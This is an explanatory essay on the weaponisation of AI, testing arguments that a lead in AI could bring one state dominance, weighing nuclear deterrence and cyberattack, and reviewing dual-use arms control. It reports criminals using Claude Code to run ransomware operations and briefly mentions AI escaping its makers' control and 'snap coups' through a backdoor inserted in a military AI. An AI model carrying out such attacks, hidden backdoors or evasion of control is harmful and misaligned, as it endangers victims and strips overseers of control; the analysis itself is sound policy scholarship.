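# The weaponisation of artificial intelligence and the problem of containing its effects

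## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

The weaponisation of artificial intelligence (AI) means turning AI into a weapon, part of a weapon or a means of attack, whether by an army, a criminal group or an individual. Armed forces have always borrowed from civilian industry, but AI reverses the usual order of development. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, points out that national security needs and federal money drove the development of other military technologies, whereas commercial firms fund most AI and build it for civilian customers.

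Claude, a family of AI models made by the US company Anthropic, has both civilian and military uses. The public uses it to write, program and digest long documents, and in 2026 the US military used it in the war against Iran. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on the Washington Post and the Guardian, reported that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven used satellite data, surveillance feeds and other intelligence to suggest hundreds of targets, give their coordinates and rank them by importance. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These figures cover Maven as a whole and do not isolate Claude's contribution. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) said that Claude analysed the data Maven collected. Punto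 Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* reported that the military's version was derived from the public one. Office workers also want Claude to go through large amounts of material and pick out what matters.

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by moving to exclude the company from defence work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to take all its classified work off Anthropic's models. By then it was also deploying frontier models (the most capable general models of the day) tuned for military use. Anthropic lost a customer in the dispute, but the military still had the capability.

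### Models, weights and compute

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that no person wrote. Engineers begin with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. At first the weights are random and the output is nonsense. During training, the network receives an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, and produces a guess. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After this has been repeated an enormous number of times, the weights hold patterns that also work on material that was not in the training examples. This process does not fix what the model is used for, so a model that has learned to summarise a maintenance manual can also summarise an intercepted one.

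Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips and time. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Producing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N operations. Training an illustrative model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and each new token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹. The compute for one training run could instead produce about 45 trillion tokens of output. At two bytes each, the weights fill 140 gigabytes, so a model that takes a data centre to train can be carried away on a portable drive.

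Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can turn a user away. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

### Dual use and general purpose

"Dual use" has two senses, and writers on AI often switch between them. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms control and export control specialists apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. In discussions of technology and society, it has a broader sense, covering technologies with a good intended purpose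 and a harmful one that the developers did not intend, including crime and political manipulation. For example, days before Slovakia's 2023 election, an AI-generated recording surfaced in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, though whether the recording decided the result remains in dispute. This is dual use only in the broad sense. The argument about AI requires that sense because it concerns criminals as well as armies.

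Calling AI dual use proves little by itself, since machetes and cars are dual use too. Boulanin and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that Toyota's pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of ISIS about ten years ago. They also discuss DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, which says it opposes any weaponisation of its products. Combatants in Ukraine and elsewhere still fly DJI drones on a massive scale, and the AI features that let a photographer's drone follow a person are just as useful to a soldier. They argue that AI differs from the truck because it lowers the skill a sophisticated attack requires, lets an attacker work at much larger scale, and might open new ways to do harm. Only the last of these would be a difference in kind rather than degree, and for it the study relies on one experiment, in which generative AI designed new toxic molecules.

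A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving. A technology can be dual use without being general. Enriched uranium, for example, fuels reactors and bombs but has few other uses. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) suggests that many AI systems should be called "omni-use", and contrasts them with lasers, combustion engines and aircraft. An observer could infer a military application of each of those from the device itself, but could not infer the range of things an AI system can do from any single application. Limiting a general-purpose technology may affect hospitals, farms and schools that have nothing to do with weapons, whereas limiting a narrow dual-use technology burdens one industry.

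### Three forms of weaponisation

The best-known example of AI built into weapons is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) reports what may have been the first use of such a weapon in combat, citing a 2021 UN Security Council document. A drone whose software keeps a target in view while a pilot decides whether to fire also has built-in AI but is much less autonomous.

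*AI that helps people make or use other weapons* includes Maven, which is decision support, meaning software that analyses information or recommends targets and actions to a human who decides. The category also covers AI that helps people make weapons, and the standard example is the toxic-molecule experiment. According to the Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, the experiment began when a computational toxicology company looked into the dual-use risks of drug-discovery AI as part of an initiative at the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A forum essay, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, argues that this sort of research might increase insecurity more than AI inside weapons ever will, by finding cheaper and more lethal ways to cause mass damage. That is a forecast, and the essay concedes that some of the capabilities it describes may arrive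 only with superintelligent systems.

*AI systems that carry out attacks themselves.* In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to plan and carry out parts of ransomware operations, in which attackers steal or lock data and demand payment. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the tool selected the data to steal, set the ransom amounts and wrote the threatening notes. The criminals still started the operations and profited from them, but the AI did work that would otherwise have needed a skilled team.

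A regulator would have to intervene at a different point for each form of weaponisation. An inspector can in principle examine a weapon with AI inside it. Advice on making a weapon leaves no such object to examine, so controls have to apply to the model, its users or the materials they need. An attack that runs entirely in software may involve no hardware beyond ordinary computers.

### The premises

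With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A lead in AI could bring dominance. In the extreme version its holder gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.
2. Harmful and beneficial uses share the same capability, so nobody can remove the harmful ones and leave the rest untouched.
3. The capability spreads, because copying a model costs little and know-how travels.
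4. Rivals therefore race to arm, each fearing what another would do with a lead.
5. The effects of AI, beneficial and harmful alike, therefore escape control unless special measures hold them.

The last step in the argument is the problem of containment. Containment means the ability to monitor, limit or stop a technology's spread and harmful effects, and it is central to the technologist Mustafa Suleyman's account. The problem also covers benefits, because they are as hard to confine as harms. A state that wants to deny a model to its enemies will usually end up denying it to some researchers and firms as well.

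Premises 2 and 3 together do most to support the conclusion. If harmful uses could be cleanly separated from beneficial ones, states could ban the harmful ones. If only a few actors held the technology, they could bargain among themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. A race requires only that governments believe premise 1, so proving that AI dominance is impossible would not stop one unless governments accepted the proof. Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension, since a capability that spreads quickly is a poor basis for lasting dominance. A defender of the argument can reply that a short lead might be enough, or that old capabilities spread while the newest stay scarce, but each reply needs its own evidence.

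The next three sections test premises 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Two sections then describe weaponisation in practice, one on armed forces and the other on cyber and biological attack. The section on arms races tests premise 4, and the sections on agreements between states and on controls over chips, models and access test premise 5.

### Where the argument comes from

Brundage and colleagues made an early statement of the argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They defined dual use in both its senses and looked for guidance in chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology, all fields where governments or scientists had some experience of restraining harmful uses. They left open whether AI posed any unique challenge as a dual-use technology.

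Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote *The Age of AI* (2021). According to Joshua Huminski's review in Diplomatic Courier, they hold that AI is the first technology that is easy to develop and deploy, has both civilian and military uses, and has great destructive potential. Goodreads' *The Age of AI and Our Human Future Quotes* reproduces the comparison behind this claim. Railways carried goods to market and soldiers to battle, but had no destructive potential of their own. Nuclear technology is often dual use and enormously destructive, but it needs complicated infrastructure, which lets governments keep relatively secure control of it. Hunting rifles are widespread and have civilian and military uses, but nobody can do strategic damage with one.

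The book also supplies much of premise 4. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, it says that if the United States and its allies halted their work on AI, the result would be "a less balanced world" and no more peaceful. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry A. Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, adds that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Secrecy intensifies the race. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, describes rivals who must guess at each other's AI and therefore build for the worst case, whereas the two Cold War superpowers could count each other's warheads. Dual use adds to the uncertainty because, as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) noted, it makes the militarisation of civilian AI difficult to monitor. None of these writers treats the race as a reason to give up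 on restraint. Gardels reports that the book calls for regular talks between rivals and a non-proliferation effort backed by the threat of force.

Later writers have kept the nuclear comparison but shifted its emphasis. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies speed of diffusion as the main difference, since fission requires rare materials while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) stress that states could enforce rules and limit the spread of the bomb by securing uranium, and they recommend that AI also be viewed as a matter of national security. Boulanin and colleagues describe the comparison as highly debated and report that many in the AI community think it distracts from nearer harms such as disinformation.

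The three-property claim may go too far in calling AI the first technology of its kind. Donald Williams, a US Air Force major who reviewed *The Age of AI* for Air University Press, doubted that the book's historical examples show AI to be fundamentally unlike earlier revolutionary technologies, and suggested automatic weapons as a comparison. Biological engineering, which is on the 2018 list, looks like a harder case for the book. It has civilian and military uses, could be catastrophic, and requires far less industrial plant than a nuclear weapon. AI may therefore be an extreme member of a small class that already existed, though the argument's premises would still hold.

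Easy spread also covers two separate properties, the ease of copying a trained model and the ease of training a new one. *The Age of AI* says that AIs, once trained, "may be copied easily and run on relatively small machines". Two years later Kissinger and Allison wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and mass computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about copying and the second is about training, which can take far more computation than running a copy. What a government could control depends heavily on which property premise 3 refers to.

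Destructive potential is the least settled of the properties. A model does damage only through something else, such as a missile, a pathogen or a computer network. Railways carried armies to battle but still count as harmless in themselves, and by that standard a system like Maven looks closer to a railway than to a bomb, because it speeds up the use of weapons the military already had. The case that AI has destructive potential is stronger for systems that design new weapons or carry out attacks themselves, but it depends on how capable those systems are now and how much more capable they become.

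## Whether a lead in AI could let one state dominate the rest

People who call AI a dominating technology can mean three things. Some mean that it will reshape every other technology, as electricity did. Others mean that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else. Still others fear that AI will escape its makers' control and dominate them too. One of these claims can be true even if the others are false. Electricity transformed every industrial country without letting any one of them dominate the rest, and an AI that nobody controls would be of little use to the state that built it.

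*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion along similar lines. Followers of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Followers of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others, and followers of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of it. The last two groups mostly agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to bring dominance over rivals assumes that the operators could.

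### The case for dominance

The case runs through five steps.

1. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead becomes a large one.
2. The leader turns its lead in AI into better military technology.
3. That technology defeats nuclear retaliation, so even a nuclear power cannot deter the leader.
4. Rivals fail to copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work in time.
5. The leader turns military superiority into political control.

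A decisive strategic advantage requires all of these steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of all of them holding at only about 33 per cent. Lesser kinds of dominance require fewer steps, and the advocates differ in how many steps they argue for.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in AI could let one state dominate the rest. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still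 won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and stealth, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks, a lead of months might be enough. He also says explicitly that the advantage would hold against nuclear deterrents.

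*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of dominance that a state could gain from AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It might achieve this with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. The paper compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not recommend trying for one, because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt.

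Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a more cautious version of this argument in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which was based on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and the first problem Mitre lists is that it might suddenly yield a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that the victim cannot strike back through its own computers. The phrase echoes the Cold War's "splendid first strike", a nuclear attack that destroys every weapon the victim could retaliate with. Mitre's version is much weaker, because the victim would still have its missiles and the attacker would dominate only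 below the nuclear level.

### From faster research to better weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates how AI might speed up AI research. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human pace and its developer ran 10,000 copies, they would in theory match a million human researchers. The overall gain would be far smaller because the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. But the paper points out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

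Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year, and one state is six months ahead. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If the leader's research now becomes ten times faster, its capability doubles five times in the six months the follower needs to reach the point where the speed-up began. The leader is then 32 times as capable. After that the ratio stops growing, provided the follower's research speeds up just as much. The ratio would keep growing only if each advance made the next one come faster still. Amadori and colleagues report that people who believe a lead could bring dominance expect something like this, and that they also expect AI to ease shortages of chips and energy, for instance by designing better chips. Nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating in this way for long.

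Whether a lead in AI would let one state dominate the rest depends heavily on how fast capability grows. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in capability. If capability rose gradually, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. They set out these conditions for dominance to argue that racing for it is self-defeating, but a supporter of racing could also accept the conditions.

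A state still has to turn good weapon designs into working weapons. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to reorganise around the new equipment. This would take thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things they do not share. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends mainly on its government and society.

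The Gulf War fits this objection better than Aschenbrenner's argument. It shows that superior technology can win a conventional war quickly, but the 100-hour ground campaign followed more than five weeks of bombing, and the coalition had spent years building, buying and practising with the equipment it used. A state that reached superintelligence eighteen months ahead of its rivals would have eighteen months to do all of that. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would do the building. He imagines rapidly multiplying factories that turn out billions of drones, and economic growth in the tens of per cent a year, but concedes that unknown limits and "many frictions" could slow this down.

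A further difficulty is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, as Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Game theorists call this playing a mixed strategy. Suppose an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfect planner will guard the wrong road half the time. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on a deception that French and British generals might have seen through in time to encircle the attackers. An AGI might have picked the best available gamble, but it could still have lost.

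Weisiger also draws on the war in Ukraine, where each improvement in drones has led to jamming, netting and other countermeasures. Whatever gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target, so an AI-equipped army would need constant replacements and would be limited by how fast they could be supplied. He accepts that the gap between advanced and backward armies would widen, but expects smaller, though real, gains against an advanced army that lacked only AGI.

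These arguments give strong reasons to doubt that a state could win by cleverness alone, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could win by sheer mass. A defender with enough drones to guard both roads does not need to guess which one the enemy will take, and an army whose factories outproduce the enemy's ten to one can keep fighting despite heavy losses of equipment. Much therefore depends on the mainly economic question of whether AI would bring the industrial explosion that Aschenbrenner describes.

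The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the states that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it through their whole economy, and that inventing it or leading its newest industry matters less. In his account, Germany excelled in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and used machine tools almost everywhere. Katzke and Futerman cite an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe when they say that AI need not give its leading developer a decisive military advantage if it spreads gradually, as technology did in the industrial revolution. Mitre similarly told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first.

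Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might choose to make China a "fast follower". They would let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and count on using the technology better.

Those who expect dominance can reply that a superintelligence, unlike electric motors and other earlier general-purpose technologies, might spread its own use by redesigning factories and training the people who work in them. This is a fair reply to an argument from history, and Katzke and Futerman leave room for it by treating a sudden leap to superintelligence as a separate case. It is weaker against Fearon's argument, which concerns institutions that must agree to change. If AI arrives gradually, Ding's argument looks like a much better guide.

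### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle to one state using a lead in AI to dominate the rest. Before 1945 a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a state's safety depended on its relative size. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of that of the United States, but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear warheads. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the two sides bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding after it has lost on the battlefield, and it may care more about the outcome.

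The leader in AI could escape nuclear retaliation only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Aschenbrenner expects both to become possible. He pictures sensors that locate the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that infiltrate a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Fearon's evidence on missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders stopped 99 per cent of some 300 projectiles, many of them slow drones. That rate was a great success against conventional explosives, but it would have let three warheads through if the attackers had fired 300 nuclear ones. Fearon adds that attackers can send decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or warheads that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. States that feared a perfect shield would also have reason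 to smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along existing drug-smuggling routes. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Defenders of the case reply to all such objections that superintelligence would think of things people cannot. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes "unknown unknowns" among its superweapons, and cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard sketched the chain reaction. Fearon thinks this reply makes discussion pointless. If an AI may do anything that physics allows, including controlling the minds of a country's leaders, then no policy protects anyone, and it would be foolish to let even one's own government have it. The Rutherford story is a good warning against confident denials, but it does not make any particular weapon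 more likely. Fearon does not need to deny that one will appear, because his claim is that the other side would have a chance to respond.

#### Finding missile submarines

Submarines are the best test because they carry the warheads an attacker would find hardest to destroy. Seawater blocks light and radio waves within a fairly short distance, so a hunter must rely mostly on sound. AI could help by combining faint signals from many instruments and identifying which come from a submarine. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the possible result as a "transparent ocean".

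To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to locate and destroy every one of its submarines at nearly the same moment, and also deal with its mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each. If these chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and one could destroy many cities. The chances might not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine may well find its sister ships, and this would improve the attacker's odds. But no government could find out by how much because, as Fearon stresses, nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and its success would depend on thousands of pieces of hardware working as intended.

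The submarines' owner can also make the search harder. Fearon lists decoys and other deception, and warheads hidden on the seabed or in remote orbits. He passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

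Fearon also relies on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that merging so many sensor readings into one reliable picture may be impossible for any computer. This part of the case is weaker than the rest, because results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the worst case of a problem, and a hunter might need only an approximate one. However, the hider can use decoys to bring the problem closer to the worst case.

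The defenders' best reply is that new submarines take many years to build, so a sudden advance in detection might leave a gap before the hiders caught up. But the hunter would also need time to place and connect sensors across whole oceans, and rivals might well notice. Disarming Britain would be a far smaller task than disarming Russia, because Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has one of them on patrol. A decisive strategic advantage, however, requires disarming every nuclear power at once, which is harder to imagine than disarming a small one.

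Weisiger doubts that rational leaders would attempt a disarming nuclear strike, because a single surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. Fearon mostly agrees about deliberate attacks, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Even a modest improvement in first-strike technology could make that fear worse. So AI might weaken nuclear stability without giving any state dominance.

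#### A disabling cyberattack

A cyberattack looks more promising for the leading state, because it needs no fleet or factories and software can act everywhere at once. But the attacker would have to find flaws in many separate systems, break in unnoticed, wait, and then disable them all at the same time. A defender who discovered one intrusion would look for others.

Better AI helps find software flaws. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could discover vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes this as a sign that AI is now finding flaws at scale. Anthropic's partners used the model to find and fix bugs before its public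 release, which helped the defence. A state planning a surprise attack would instead keep such a model secret, leave the flaws open, and have to hope that nobody else's model found them.

Weisiger observes that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not disabled Ukrainian society. He adds that an AI has no reliable way past an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, did reach disconnected machines, probably on infected USB drives. But it had one type of target and its makers could tolerate failure, whereas a disarming attack would have to cross every air gap on the same day.

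Nuclear forces are among the hardest targets to hack. Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping for them, and encrypted orders backed by printed tables of random codes. He also points out that disabling a command system is temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or by overthrowing the government. A defender of the dominance case could say that a few hours of paralysis would be enough for those strikes, but it might not be enough against submarines. Britain would be one of the hardest nuclear powers to disarm by hacking, even though it is the easiest to disarm by finding its submarines. Its prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government at home has been destroyed, so cutting communications would not disarm the boat on patrol.

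Fearon concedes that, below the nuclear level, an AI capability held by only one side could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least for a time, if it fixed every vulnerability in its owner's systems while crippling the enemy's command and intelligence. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such tools, he thinks the effect might be mildly peaceful, because neither could trust its own equipment to work. The cyber case therefore gives real support to the idea that a lead in AI could bring dominance below the nuclear level, but rather little to the idea that it could bring a strategic monopoly.

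### How long a lead would last

A temporary advantage is decisive only if its holder uses it before others catch up. Situational Awareness makes confident claims about what a lead in AI would bring, but it is pessimistic about keeping one. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China could manufacture chips good enough for advanced AI, and that over the past decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He expected American firms to have better algorithms, perhaps worth a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power. But he thought their security was so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms or the trained model itself. By his account, the United States would lose its lead unless it acted to protect it.

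Public rankings show rapid turnover among leading AI models. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

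This fits poorly with an early forecast from Anthropic. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors, obtained by TechCrunch, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have barely begun, so the forecast has not failed yet.

Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a lead between states would last. The figure counts models, so a company that replaces its own best model adds to the turnover. More importantly, first place passed from one American company to another, so the United States stayed ahead throughout. American companies can hire one another's researchers and buy chips from the same suppliers, while the US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. In Epoch's table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models listed, scored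 153.2 in May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 six months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.3 by April 2026.

Six months is a rough figure. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks and that scores shift as new data come in. The uncertainty ranges for Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3 Pro nearly coincide, so either could be the stronger model, and even the ranges for Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap slightly. The index also measures language models rather than military strength, and it can miss systems that companies or governments keep private. No benchmark would predict what would happen if a state pooled its companies' work in wartime or attacked the other side's data centres.

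Still, the figure allows a rough test of Aschenbrenner's comparison. Six months of research at ten times the normal pace yields five years of progress. To match the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War, research would have to run 40 to 60 times faster throughout the six months, in weapons as well as in AI, and the leader would have to field the results at once. With a two-year lead, the required speed-up would fall to 10 to 15 times. A lead as short as today's could therefore be decisive only with the most extreme speed-ups, whereas a lead of several years would make smaller ones dangerous too.

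### From military superiority to political control

Weisiger argues that winning on the battlefield would not guarantee the leading state political control. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States had all the military capacity it needed but could not impose the form of government it wanted. In the Gulf War, the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Weisiger does not expect AI propaganda to solve this problem. He argues that no wording would persuade people to act against their core interests, and that a population that suspected every friendly message of being machine-made propaganda might resist even harder.

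Those who believe a lead in AI could bring dominance can answer that past occupiers ran short of soldiers, police and informers. Aschenbrenner describes millions of robotic police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection, which he fears a dictator would use at home. An occupying power could use the same tools, and if they worked as described, Afghanistan and Iraq would be poor precedents. The tools are speculative, but the argument about occupation may be easier to believe than the one about nuclear weapons because it depends less on outwitting an armed opponent.

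The leader might also seek something less than occupation. Amadori and colleagues explain that a state with a decisive advantage could use threats or force to stop every other AI programme, which would make its position permanent without requiring it to govern anyone. Situational Awareness has a milder plan, in which a coalition of democracies uses its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Stopping a programme is a smaller task than running a country, but it has not been easy. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet Fearon notes that it has not been able to make the Kim regime give up its nuclear weapons programme. The same threats would carry much more weight against a state without nuclear weapons.

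The winner also might not be a state. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI, perhaps through a backdoor that an engineer has inserted, overrides the government that paid for it. A robotic army that obeys one person perfectly is as dangerous to that person's colleagues as to foreign enemies. A government that funds a bid for dominance would need to be sure it could trust its own AI company and the few people there who could give the system orders.

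## Whether harmful uses can be separated from beneficial ones

A government that doesn't want to dominate anyone might still want to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and keep the rest. According to the argument's second premise, it could not do this, because harmful and beneficial uses draw on the same capability. States have faced this problem with other technologies and have sometimes solved it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) seeks to explain why states managed to limit some dual-use weapons and not others.

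Their theory uses the narrower sense of dual use, which distinguishes military from civilian uses, whereas the premise is about harmful and beneficial ones. But wherever the line is drawn, a treaty can work only if the parties can tell when someone has broken it.

### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability is the ease with which an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical properties. A battleship's heavy guns and armour distinguish it from a cargo ship, whereas a dangerous microbe is invisible. The second is the development pathway, since an observer learns little from watching a production line that makes both weapons and civilian goods. The third is doctrine and deployment, which can distinguish objects that are technically alike, as when an army keeps its rockets in silos and a space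 agency launches from open pads. The fourth is speed of conversion, which determines how much warning an observer gets before a civilian asset becomes a military one.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's pervasiveness, which is the range of tasks it performs and how deeply its users rely on it. It also depends on marginal cost, because people find more uses for something cheap.

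Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect. If a weapons plant looks like an ordinary factory, rivals need either excellent intelligence or inspectors inside the building to find out what it makes. High integration means that inspectors also see things they did not come to check. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed ones also learns how many drones it could produce in wartime, where sabotage would do the most damage, and perhaps how its power systems work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security.

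States can usually manage one of these problems at a time. When both are severe, they need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: states need little extra monitoring, and inspections reveal little else (2 episodes) | Modest prospects: states must restrict what inspectors see (16 episodes) |
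| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (6 episodes) | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (5 episodes) |

### What happened to 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on all 24 technologies they could identify that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Five of these (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed so much over time that they appear twice, which makes 29 episodes.

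The two episodes in the most favourable cell were space technology until 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970. Both produced agreements.

Where technologies were widely used but their military and civilian forms were easy to tell apart, states limited many conventional weapons while excluding inspectors or restricting their access. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 provided for no inspections, because a foreign intelligence service could recognise a battleship under construction by its guns and armour. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspectors to check numbers of combat aircraft and armoured vehicles, but restricted when and where they could go. Limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes also fall into this category, but they are poor evidence because the victors in a war imposed them on the losers.

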